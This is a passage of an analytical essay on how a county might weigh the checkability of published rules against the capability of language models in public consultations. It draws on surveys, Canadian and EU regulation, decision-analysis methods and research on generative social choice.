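Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. They asked how important it was that an AI system's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. In the first study, 170 people rated 20 uses of AI from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided for a person and AI that only made a recommendation. This suggests people may still want an explanation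 when organisers tell them the software only gives advice.

Samples representative of the US and UK populations gave similar answers, rating explanations about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. Those uses also differed in other ways, so Nussberger and colleagues described the same five uses, including vaccine allocation and hiring, with either high or low stakes. High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity of whatever the AI was allocating raised it by 0.49 points.

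The pattern changed when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

However, stakes had only a small effect on this choice. The effect was 0.42 points when each person compared several versions of a case, and 0.28 points (0.06 standard deviations) in a larger study where each of 1,344 people saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The researchers call effects of this size "extremely small". They also note that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. The slider's extremes are also unlike most real choices, since nobody would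 propose an explainable system that was never right.

Even a small effect in this direction is awkward for Grossi's rule. As the stakes rise, the rule increasingly favours the method that people can check, while these participants moved slightly towards the method that gets more answers right. Both reactions are reasonable, because higher stakes increase the harm a wrong result does and also the need to justify the result. If the two grow at the same rate, the stakes don't affect which method is better. The exception for minor decisions makes sense only if the need for legitimacy grows faster than the value of capability, and Grossi doesn't argue that it does.

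Two citizens' juries in the UK each brought together 18 members of the public for five days to compare three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors considered two healthcare scenarios and two from other fields. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

Jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of decisions on people and society, and the prospect of more efficient services. Those who stressed explainability thought it would help people learn and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct biases in the system. These 36 people can't represent the whole country, but they had much longer to think than someone answering a survey. Their votes suggest that people's preferences depend on the field as well as the stakes, so a county shouldn't assume that its residents will weigh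 accuracy against explainability in the same way for a public debate as for a diagnosis.

One reason to expect a difference is that accuracy has a clear meaning for a diagnosis, a translation or a count of how many people raised a concern, but there is no correct slate.

A patient and a doctor also usually want the same result, and a correct diagnosis gives the patient most of what they came for. In a county budget debate, some residents will lose even if every summary is perfect, and they need a reason to accept the outcome. Unlike a patient, they can't seek a second opinion or choose a different plan.

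Personal and collective decisions can both involve scarcity. Five places on a slate are scarce when residents have posted thousands of ideas, so people may want an explanation of who got them. But scarcity also moved Nussberger and colleagues' participants towards accuracy when they had to choose between accuracy and explanation, and it isn't obvious what they would count as accuracy in a slate. Their study covered explanations, not whether outsiders could repeat a computation. To study Grossi's exception, researchers would have to ask people directly about routing, summaries and slates, and describe what each method lets people check.

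The researchers also worry about "intellectual debt" in high-stakes uses. This is the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for answers that people use without understanding them, and the researchers warn that the risk grows when several AI systems interact. This can easily happen on a deliberation platform. The router affects who votes on what, and those votes affect the map and the slate, so an unexplained bias in a seemingly minor function can carry over into the final report.

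Using a simple method doesn't guarantee that officials will explain it. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccine scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### Official rules that scale with impact

Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for its departments when a decision has a greater impact. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The answers place a system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. The level depends partly on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

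The maximum risk score is 169 points. Questions about impact account for up to 52 points, questions about data for up to 55, and questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its output, for only 15. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their possible points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 90 risk points would score 53% and fall into Level III, but the deduction would lower its score to 45% and move it to Level II.

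The level determines what the department must do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these duties at the two extremes:

| | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Outside review | None | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | A person must decide |
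| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | A personal one with every refusal |
| Approval | None | The Treasury Board |

The board has since revised the directive. According to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into compliance. The current assessment tool still has four levels, with stricter review and more human involvement at higher levels.

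Whether a system uses deep learning is the first question under Grossi's rule, but not under this scheme. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to both rule-based systems and neural networks if they replace or assist human judgment. It excludes plain calculations and clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. A department could therefore face the same duties whether it scored applicants with a short formula or a language model.

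The guide also treats the same function differently depending on how its output is used. It covers a summary of a client's details that helps an officer decide on eligibility, but not a summary of a news article for colleagues. It also covers a system that makes only one of the decisions leading to the final one. This supports judging routing by its place in the whole process, although the guide is about decisions on individual clients.

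The Canadian scheme's assessment tool includes a suggestion that departments review a system more often if it handles many cases or affects many people. In Grossi's example, a decision being both frequent and low-stakes is a reason to relax his rule. Canadian officials, however, see that a fault in a busy system can affect more people before anybody corrects it.

Most public deliberation would probably fall outside the directive, which covers administrative decisions. These affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and a consultation normally doesn't decide anyone's case. The directive also doesn't bind provinces or cities. The guide lists email spam filters among the systems the directive doesn't cover, though a similar filter on a consultation could remove a citizen's only contribution. The guide does encourage departments to follow the directive voluntarily when a system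 supports policy decisions, which would include a tool that summarised a national consultation.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for permitted systems according to a system's purpose, not a total score. Under Recital 62, systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, should count as high-risk. The exception is tools whose output people don't encounter directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics.

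A router on a platform that hosts a debate before a referendum wouldn't qualify for that exception, because participants see what it selects. But its developers could argue that they meant to inform voters, not to influence them. An ordinary consultation on a county plan involves neither an election nor a referendum, so this category wouldn't cover it even if the stakes were high.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July to postpone them. *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), by the trade association Leaseurope, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that aren't part of another product. Until then, organisers of referendum debates will have to decide how much checking their routers need without these duties to guide them.

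## Weighted sum, minimum standard or entry condition

An organiser who knows what is at stake still needs a way to balance legitimacy against capability. Grossi writes that the trade-off should be "actively weighted", but he doesn't say how.

Suppose a county is choosing how to report a public debate to its officials. A published rule would pick comments by a stated formula. A language model with open weights would write a digest, and the county would log every run so that others could repeat it. A closed model would write a better digest, but only its vendor could run it again. These are invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

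| Method | Legitimacy | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Open-weight model with logged runs | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Closed model | 0.3 | 0.95 |

No method beats another on both values, so the county can't choose from the table alone. It could take a weighted sum of the two values, set a minimum for either one, or use an entry condition to rule out some methods. These approaches don't all lead to the same method.

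### A weighted sum

The county could give each value a weight and add them up:

score = w × legitimacy + (1 − w) × capability

Here w is the weight on legitimacy, between 0 and 1. The closed model scores highest if w is below 1/4, the open model if w is between 1/4 and 1/3, and the published rule if w is above 1/3.

These thresholds correspond to how much capability the county would give up for one point of legitimacy. Switching from the closed model to the open one gains 0.3 of legitimacy and loses 0.1 of capability, so it is worthwhile if the county would give up at least a third of a point. Going on to the published rule gains another 0.3 of legitimacy but loses 0.15 of capability, so the county would have to be willing to give up at least half a point.

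Designers of interpretable models sometimes set a similar price. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin describes algorithms that minimise

error + λ × size

where size can be the number of logical conditions in the model. If λ is 0.01, the designer will give up one percentage point of accuracy to make the model one condition shorter.

Stating the weight shows people exactly what they disagree about, but the resulting ranking can be fragile. At w = 0.3, the published rule scores 0.76, the open model 0.775 and the closed model 0.755, so a small error in any of the six original scores could change the order.

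An official British example is fragile in the same way. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) supplements the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. In its example, option C overtakes option A by 83 to 82.5 when one criterion's weight rises from 50% to 60% and the weights of two others fall. However, C's score on another criterion is 40 in the first table and 80 in the later calculations. With 40, C would get 75 and A would stay ahead.

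A weighted sum also allows a high score on one value to make up for any failing on the other. At w = 0.2, a method with perfect capability that residents had no reason to accept would score 0.8, against 0.74 for the published rule. A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. If the open model's capability were 0.8 instead of 0.85, it would not score highest at any value of w, although a county might sensibly want a method that does fairly well on both.

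### A minimum on one value

A county that wants to avoid these results can set a minimum legitimacy score. If it requires at least 0.5 and then chooses the most capable method left, it gets the open model, and would still get it if that model's capability were 0.8.

British officials combine the two approaches. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests setting absolute minimums as a partial remedy when strength on one criterion shouldn't make up for weakness on another. Under the Green Book supplement, officials first discard any option that falls below the minimum on a critical factor, then weigh up the rest.

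The drawback is that a method scoring 0.49 is excluded however capable it is, while one scoring 0.51 may be chosen. A minimum is easier to defend if it marks a real difference between methods, such as whether anyone outside the vendor can check for errors.

Grossi's rule sets the minimum on capability instead, and then gives preference to the method without deep learning. It selects the published rule if 0.7 is good enough. If the county needs 0.8, the published rule fails the minimum, and Grossi's rule doesn't settle the choice between the other two because both use deep learning. A county that cares mainly about replicability could extend Grossi's rule and choose the open model.

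Under Grossi's rule, a better closed model makes no difference once the published rule is good enough, but under the weighted sum it can make a large difference. If a new closed model scored 1.0 for capability, it would have the highest score for every w below one third, and the open model would never have the highest score.

Rudin's 2018 proposal would require less sacrifice, because it bars a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. In the county's case it wouldn't bar the closed model, since the published rule is 0.25 behind. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which whoever deploys the black box must show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Grossi doesn't say who has to show that a simple method isn't good enough. If the county has to, it can't use a language model until it has seriously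 tried a published rule.

Rudin also suggests a milder requirement that organisations introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are. These reports could show that choosing an interpretable method would not reduce accuracy. For example, COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending in the US justice system, uses more than 130 factors, but a published list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

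### An entry condition

An entry condition determines which methods the county may consider, and capability matters only among those that pass. Election officials already use such conditions. The Election Assistance Commission (2025), a US federal agency, explains that its current guidelines require voting systems to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected change to the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the vote. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement with paper records that officials can audit. Verified Voting, a US group that campaigns for checkable elections, considers a system without such evidence unacceptable, however reliable and easy to use it is.

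French law contains another example. According to the Défenseur des droits (2025), France's public rights ombudsman, the Constitutional Council has ruled that officials may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the oversight and validation of the body responsible. The ruling makes no exception for accurate algorithms.

Syed and colleagues propose an entry condition for software that chooses which arguments people read before a binding vote. It consists of seven criteria:

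| Criterion | Test | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism: the same evidence and settings give the same slate | Run the method twice on a frozen copy of the data | Two people with the same data and settings see different slates, with no published reason |
| Evidence locality: an argument's score depends only on that argument and a stated, limited set of related ones | Change an argument outside that set and see whether the score moves | A score depends on the whole collection |
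| Author blindness: the score ignores who wrote the argument, though it may count separate authors | Swap the authors' names and compare the rankings | Reputation or a verified account raises an argument |
| Semantic abstinence: the method doesn't read the text when choosing | Replace each text with a code and compare the slates | Software judges what an argument means or whether it is any good |
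| Reproducibility: people can reconstruct every past slate | Rebuild an old slate from the archive | An audit can establish the vote count but not what voters saw |
| Contestability: each score splits into named parts that trace back to public records | List the parts and add them up | The explanation is itself the output of a model |
| Configurability: each participant controls the settings | Give two people different settings and check both slates | The operator presents one ranking as neutral |

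Syed and colleagues argue that an opaque learned ranker fails at least four of these because of how it is built: evidence locality, semantic abstinence, reproducibility and contestability. Reproducibility doesn't belong on that list if the model has open weights and the operator keeps good records. The county's open model could pass the tests for reproducibility and determinism. It would still fail evidence locality because any comment can affect the whole digest, semantic abstinence because the model has to read the text, and contestability because nobody can split the digest into parts that add up.

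Some simple algorithms would fail too. Polis's map violates evidence locality because one person's vote can shift the axes for everyone. Harmonic scoring appears to violate it as well, since an idea's value depends on what else is on the slate. A county that applied all seven criteria to every function would lose every text summary and some of the methods Grossi's rule favours, including ones designed to represent minorities.

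A narrower condition is that the public can recompute the result. If any resident must be able to do this on an ordinary computer, only the published rule passes. If a university or a funded auditor may do it on the public's behalf, the open model also passes, and the county would choose it because it is more capable.

Syed and colleagues defend strict conditions by comparing them with the secret ballot. People insist on secret voting because they think secrecy matters more to a fair vote than better measurement does. Nobody claims that it measures preferences more accurately than open voting, and it makes individual votes impossible to audit. Syed and colleagues also liken an opaque ranker to a vote count that is demonstrably accurate but that nobody can audit, which would be unsuitable for an election. On this view, no advantage in quality could justify an opaque ranker, although their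 simulations also suggested that the advantage would be small.

The comparison with the secret ballot shows that a procedural property can outrank accuracy, but not that checkability does. Secrecy makes votes harder to check, and democracies accept this to protect voters from pressure.

The comparison with vote counting is closer. A voting machine may have been right in every earlier test, but the losers need evidence about the count in this election. Similarly, a language model's good record on past debates doesn't prove that it summarised the current one fairly. But officials can replace an unauditable machine with a hand count, whereas no published rule can replace a written summary. The comparison therefore supports a strict bar much better for choosing arguments before a binding vote, the use Syed and colleagues had in mind, than for summaries or translation.

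### Whom a strict bar leaves out

A strict requirement can exclude people who need a method it rules out. Disability groups have made this objection to rules that require paper ballots. *Making Voting Accessible to Voters with Print Disabilities* (American Association of People with Disabilities, 2023) reports that 5 to 10 percent of Americans can't read standard print because of a visual or physical impairment. The association argues that any paper mandate will "inevitably disenfranchise" such voters, because many of them can't mark, check and cast a paper ballot privately and without help.

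Wisconsin Watch (2025) reports that disability advocates want people to be able to vote electronically from home, while cybersecurity experts warn that current technology can't guarantee that nobody will hack or alter those ballots. Over a dozen other states already allow some people to vote this way, evidently having decided that access can justify an exception to the usual security standard.

The people at risk in a public debate include those who struggle with official language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that language models can simplify this language for people with cognitive disabilities, migrants and elderly people. If a county bars language models from every function, some of these residents may be unable to follow the debate at all.

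An average legitimacy score would barely reflect this. Suppose 10,000 people want to take part, and 400 of them need machine translation to do so. If the process scores 0.9 for everyone else and 0 for them, the average is still 0.864. The process would look highly legitimate, even though 400 of the county's residents would have no reason to accept it.

The objection depends on the barred method being the only one that would work. A county can hire interpreters or write its material in plain language, and may be able to afford this for a few hundred residents. There is also little evidence yet on how well language models serve people who need this help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that large studies such as the Habermas Machine experiment didn't examine differences between subgroups, and warns that a model's biases could override minority views.

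Making an exception only for the people who need it can harm them. The National Federation of the Blind's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Americans with Disabilities Voting Rights Act* explains why blind voters shouldn't be the only ones to use ballot-marking machines. The machines often print ballots of a different size or shape from hand-marked ones, so officials could tell which votes came from blind people. Anyone may use the machines, and secrecy is better protected if many people do. In a small community, a platform that labelled only some comments as machine-translated could likewise reveal who wrote them. Offering everybody the same language help would reduce that risk.

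Syed and colleagues would let a language model help people write their arguments, as long as it doesn't decide which arguments others see. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't help a resident who needs a summary because she can't read hundreds of comments.

### What the scores hide

The invented table gives legitimacy a score, but surveys can measure only acceptance. People may agree that the published rule is easier to check than the closed model without agreeing that the difference is 0.6. Minimum standards and entry conditions require less precision, because the county only has to decide whether each method meets them.

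Weights are meaningless without a scale. If the council decides that legitimacy and capability should count equally (w = 0.5), the original scores favour the published rule. But suppose the county's analysts rescale each value so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 100, as British officials often do. The published rule then gets 100 for legitimacy and 0 for capability, the closed model gets 0 and 100, and the open model gets 50 and 60. Although nobody has changed their mind, equal weights now favour the open model, with 55 points against 50 for each of the others.

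For this reason, the British guidance rejects weights based on importance alone and recommends "swing weighting", which bases each criterion's weight on how much the difference between the worst and best options matters. Safety is very important in a family car, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them. The county's councillors should therefore ask whether the gap in legitimacy between the closed model and the published rule matters more to them than the gap in capability.

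Someone also has to choose the weights, which is a political decision. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a French institute of political studies, assesses applicants with its own formula instead of the education ministry's. The formula, which its designer calls "a sociological choice", compares students' grades with their class average and deliberately favours some disadvantaged groups. The Défenseur des droits reports that in 2023, pupils from a scheme to widen access made up 19% of the applicants who qualified under the institute's formula, but would have made up 3% of those who qualified under the ministry's.

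The Government Analysis Function separates the experts who assess how each option performs from the people whose preferences set the weights. It adds that organisers can often limit the weighting to people with a strategic view of the problem. In a county, those people could be the officials whose plans residents are criticising. An elected council that sets the weights in public, before anyone has seen the results, would be harder to accuse of rigging the choice. Syed and colleagues' answer is to let participants choose their own settings, which works for a slate that each person reads alone. But officials receive one report, so somebody has to choose its settings for everyone.

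A weighted sum can also count the same benefit twice. A method that identifies the concerns of small groups is more capable, and it gives those groups more reason to accept the result. Suppose 0.1 of each language model's legitimacy score is credit for covering small groups, which the capability score already measures. Without that credit, the open model's legitimacy score falls to 0.5 and the closed model's to 0.2. The open model then scores highest only if w is between 0.25 and about 0.27, and a county with w = 0.3 would switch to the published rule.

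To avoid this, the county could score legitimacy only by how open the procedure is, and count coverage under capability. A minimum on legitimacy would then no longer protect small groups, so protecting them would require a separate minimum for coverage.

Sometimes the two values can't be added. A councillor asked how much a better digest is worth might reply that it depends on whether residents have any reason to trust it. British analysts treat "it depends" as a warning that a weighted sum may not be valid. If a digest that nobody has reason to accept is worthless, it makes more sense to multiply the scores, which gives 0.63 for the published rule, 0.51 for the open model and about 0.29 for the closed one.

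### An order of steps

A county could make the choice in this order:

1. Name the function by what readers have to do with the result, such as identifying residents' concerns. The list of candidates should include at least one simple method that someone has made a serious effort to build.

2. Set the stakes by considering the worst error, the people it would affect and whether anyone could correct it in time. A strict entry condition suits a binding vote better than an advisory report, for which minimum standards may be enough. If little depends on the result, the county can simply choose by capability and cost.

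3. Fix the measure and the minimums before testing. For example, readers might have to identify 80% of the concerns that at least 20 residents raised, and 70% of those raised in Spanish, and an outside team might have to be able to repeat the result. The county should also say how it will choose if several methods pass. If it wants to use weights, it should define the worst and best levels of each value now, so that the test results can't change what the weights mean.

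4. Compare the methods on past data. People could read an earlier debate in full and list its concerns, then test what readers learn from each method's output without knowing which method produced it. One debate may not be enough. If it contains 100 concerns and a method conveys 70 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, so the test can't show whether the method meets a minimum of 70%. The county should run each language model several times and check whether slightly different weights or minimums would change the choice. The Government Analysis Function advises assessing cost separately, so that a cheap method doesn't get a higher score for quality.

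5. Publish the reasons, together with the scores of the methods the county rejected and the names of those who set the standards. Residents can then see how much capability the county gave up for a method they can check, or how much openness it gave up for a better digest.

6. Review the choice on a fixed date, and sooner if a group complains that the report left it out or a better open model appears. As Syed and colleagues point out, a published rule changes only when someone edits it, and others can see the edit. A vendor can retrain a closed model without the county noticing, so a county that uses one should repeat the test before each new consultation.

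## Dividing the work between a language model and a published rule

A county can use a language model for the work that depends on what the words mean, and a published rule or a vote to decide what people see on the same platform. But Grossi's reason for the rule is that nobody can justify a result to a user if nobody can replicate the computation behind it. If a model supplies the inputs, repeating the final count won't show whether those inputs were right.

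### Labels that authors can correct

Warren County would have had to sort its 3,940 ideas before it could pick five comments per topic. Syed and colleagues describe a way to use a language model for such sorting without letting it choose what people read. When somebody submits an argument, the model labels it once with the reasons the argument gives. The author can see and correct the labels before anyone else sees the argument. The selection software then works only from the stored labels. Someone who objects to a selection can point to a public label and say it's wrong without knowing how the model works.

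Storing the labels matters because a model may assign different ones if it is run again. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* reports that Sensemaker, the tool Warren County used, puts comments in the same topics on about 90% of re-runs. At that rate, about six of 60 comments, five in each of 12 topics, would change topic on a second run.

Any reader can notice that one of the 60 comments is under the wrong heading, but a comment missing from the 60 because the model misfiled it is much harder to notice. Only its author is likely to look for it. Few Polis participants return for a second session, so the platform would have to show people the model's label for their comment as they post.

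Authors also can't choose a label that isn't on the list. In Weinberg's healthcare example, residents who wrote about undocumented people might have accepted "access and affordability" as accurate, but such a broad label would still have hidden their point. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) foresaw in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that labels might miss such nuances, and they wanted people to be able to override the model's topics with their own.

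Syed and colleagues would go further and have writers label their own arguments, with the model only making suggestions, because anyone who assigned labels centrally would have power over what people see. But writers can add false labels. In their example of a city that might extend its night buses, supporters give five reasons: access, equity, safety, cost and climate. Suppose there is room for two arguments, and the rule always adds the one with the most new labels. It first picks an argument about stranded shift workers, labelled access and equity, and the next argument can add only one more reason. If the climate argument is the other one and its writer falsely adds "safety" and "cost", the rule picks it first and the shift workers argument second. The labels then cover all five reasons, but voters still read about only three.

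People whose safety or cost arguments lost a place have a motive to complain, and anyone can compare a label with the text. Syed and colleagues accept that authors could manipulate labels and promise to discuss this among their paper's limitations, but the limitations don't mention it.

Their own rule avoids the problem by never using labels. They say a selector that uses labels violates their ban on judging content, although it would pass their test of replacing every text with a code. For an advisory consultation, stored labels that anyone can dispute seem a reasonable compromise, because they let a simple rule work topic by topic while the residents' own words remain available.

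### How generative social choice works

Labels can only help a rule choose among comments people have already written. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements and a stated procedure to decide which to keep. Participants describe their views in their own words, and the result is a slate in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants.

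The procedure sends the model two kinds of request, which the researchers call queries. A discriminative query asks how highly a particular participant would rate a particular statement. A generative query asks for a new statement that suits a group. It specifies a group S and a number r, and asks for the statement α that maximises

the r-th highest value of uᵢ(α) among the participants i in S

where uᵢ(α) is participant i's rating of α. If r equals the size of the group, the statement has to satisfy even its least satisfied member. If r is 1, it has to satisfy only one person.

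With 100 participants and room for five statements, the procedure works like this:

1. Ask the model for the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating among all 100 people.
2. Add it to the slate, and use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who would rate it highest.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. If at least 20 of the 100 people would rate the same statement 5 or more, the procedure matches at least one of them with a statement on the slate that that person would rate 5 or more. The same holds for every other rating level, and for every statement anyone could write, not just those that participants submitted. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes generative social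 choice as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

The guarantee protects only one member of the group. If 20 renters all wanted the same statement about rents, a slate that satisfied one of them and ignored the other 19 could still meet the guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 ratings that participants had given on a scale from 0 to 6. Its predictions were off by 0.93 on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

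Generative queries are harder to test because nobody knows what the best possible statement would be. GPT-4o had trouble finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering for that and asked the model only to write a statement for each group. They then kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

In large debates, the model may also be unable to take in everyone's views at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if each generative query can cover only an eighth of the participants, no procedure can guarantee representation in every case without an impractical number of queries. But if opinions follow some pattern, as they usually do, a random sample is very likely to be enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the number of participants.

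### What the experiments found

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion policy and produced five statements from their answers. A second group of 100 rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a representative slate. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

| | Generative social choice | GPT-4o asked directly |
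|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People who rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group whose members all gave one statement from the other slate at least a certain rating, and all gave their matched statement less | 5 | 9 |

Neither slate broke the guarantee on this limited test, since that would have taken a group of 20. The procedure did only slightly better on every measure, so a county would have lost little here by simply asking GPT-4o for five representative statements.

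Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. A group that makes up 10% of the participants is entitled to about 10% of the words. They also calculated how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. A group may have to be

1 / (γμ)

times as large before the guarantee protects it, and its members may end up with statements that they rate up to 2β + δ levels lower. Here β is the largest error in a predicted rating and δ is how far the ratings of a newly written statement may fall short. γ is the share of the possible supporters that the statement wins, and μ is the share of the allowed length that the model makes good use of.

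Suppose predictions can be off by one level, new statements attract 80% of the supporters they could have, and there are no other errors. A group that needed 20 members now needs 25, and its members can end up two levels worse off. The researchers proved that no procedure could do much better with such a model. β has to cover the worst prediction for any participant, not the average one. On a seven-level scale, a single prediction three levels off makes 2β the full width of the scale, so the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome.

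Boehmer and colleagues built a program called PROSE on this procedure, again using GPT-4o. They tested it on three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. They chose the Bowling Green comments by hand so that the suggestions overlapped. On a scale from 1 to 6, PROSE's Bowling Green slate scored 3.54 on average, compared with 3.06 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote when given all the comments and asked directly.

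The researchers also took 100 statements that PROSE had generated along the way and checked whether each revealed a group that the slate had neglected and that was large enough for the guarantee to cover. In Bowling Green, 5% did so for PROSE's slate and 13% for the direct slate. For the drug reviews, the figures were 10–19% and 36–65%. PROSE therefore neglected fewer groups, but even one such statement means that a slate broke the exact guarantee.

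No participant judged these slates; GPT-4o, with different instructions, estimated all the ratings. For reviews of an obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any of them scored 3.15, close to PROSE's 3.39 and above the 2.75 for the slate it wrote after reading them all. This suggests caution about the estimates, because a slate can evidently score well by matching the model's predictions of what people think. A county needs to know what its own residents think, especially when they differ from those predictions.

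*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the rule to each token as the model writes a single statement. One version is designed to make the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. The researchers think applying the rule token by token is easier to verify than judging a finished text. But participants can't vote on every word, so software still has to estimate what each of them would prefer.

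If an organiser published every candidate statement and every predicted rating, an outsider could repeat the selection in any of these systems. With an open model and good records, the outsider could repeat the predictions too. Neither check would show whether Ella would have given a statement the rating the model predicted for her, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

### Participants' approval as a check

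The organiser can ask participants to approve or reject what the model drafts. Anyone can then recount the votes, whatever produced the text. But Lazar and Manuali's two objections still apply. People may approve a statement because it is vague, or because they never saw a better one.

Nearly everyone in the invented debate could approve of "transport that works for all residents", including people on opposite sides of the bike lane dispute. An organiser can test whether a statement hides a dispute by asking those who approved it whether it supports a particular measure. If their answers split evenly, the wording has hidden their disagreement.

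Fish and colleagues reduced the risk of vague wording by asking people how well a statement captured their view, not whether they could accept it. Their slate also put opposing positions in separate statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported its legality in cases of special hardship. Vague wording is a bigger risk in systems designed to find a single statement for everyone, such as the Habermas Machine.

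It is harder to test whether the model missed a statement that more people would have supported. Suppose 60 of 100 residents approve of the model's draft, but 80 would have approved of a compromise it didn't write. An accurate count of approvals wouldn't reveal the compromise. Fish and colleagues' data allow a small test. At most six of the 100 people in their study preferred any one of GPT-4o's five direct statements to the statement they had been matched with. That is encouraging, but the same model wrote all ten statements, so both sets could omit a position it tends to overlook.

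Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics suffers from a shortage of proposals, since an open debate usually produces plenty. Fish and colleagues cite the 2016 Brexit referendum as a case where the ballot gave voters no intermediate option, though the public debate may have included some. If Lazar and Manuali are right, a county could often select from residents' own comments instead of generating new ones.

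Fish and colleagues propose a stronger check for important decisions, called "trust, but verify". Participants rate the statements on the model's slate and statements written by other participants. For each participant-written statement and each rating level, the organiser counts the people who rated that statement at or above the level but rated their matched statement on the slate below it. With 100 participants and five places on the slate, the slate fails if any count reaches 20. The organiser then repeats the process or selects a slate using participants' actual votes.

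Anyone with the ratings could do this check in a spreadsheet. It partly addresses the objection about unseen statements, because residents' own proposals compete with the model's. It can't find a good compromise that nobody wrote down, but neither could a voting rule without a language model.

### Systems in use

Sensemaker uses both a language model and a fixed procedure to produce a report. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains that Gemini identifies the topics and sorts the statements into them. Within each subtopic, a fixed procedure then uses only the votes to pick the statements with the clearest agreement or disagreement, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. Gemini summarises the chosen statements and cites them, so readers can look up the original words and votes.

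An outsider who has the votes and the stored topics can repeat both this choice and the calculation that labels agreement within a subtopic as high or low. But the label depends on how Gemini sorted the statements. If five of a subtopic's ten statements count as common ground, the rate is 50%. If Gemini had put two of the disputed statements in another subtopic, the rate would be 62.5% with the same votes.

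The overview is the hardest part to check, and busy officials may well read it first. In version 1.0.0 of the tool, Gemini writes it from its own summaries of themes, which use the text of the statements but not the votes. The overview doesn't draw on the sections about common ground and disagreement, so the part of the process that outsiders can repeat has almost no influence on it.

Jigsaw reports that 90% of the local leaders it surveyed understood the community's wishes better after seeing the report, and that they estimated an average saving of 28 days. But leaders who hadn't read the ideas themselves couldn't know what the report had left out.

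Checking how much the summary varies would have cost little. Jigsaw provides a script that repeats the summary any number of times. In April 2025 it said a full analysis of about 1,000 statements cost under $1, so ten analyses of Warren County's ideas might have cost around $40. The tool also works with open models, which would let outsiders repeat the part of the work done with Gemini.

In a national project, Jigsaw has also used AI to turn participants' conversations into draft propositions that participants then vote on. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% of participants felt the summary represented their opinions. Lazar and Manuali question this kind of approval.

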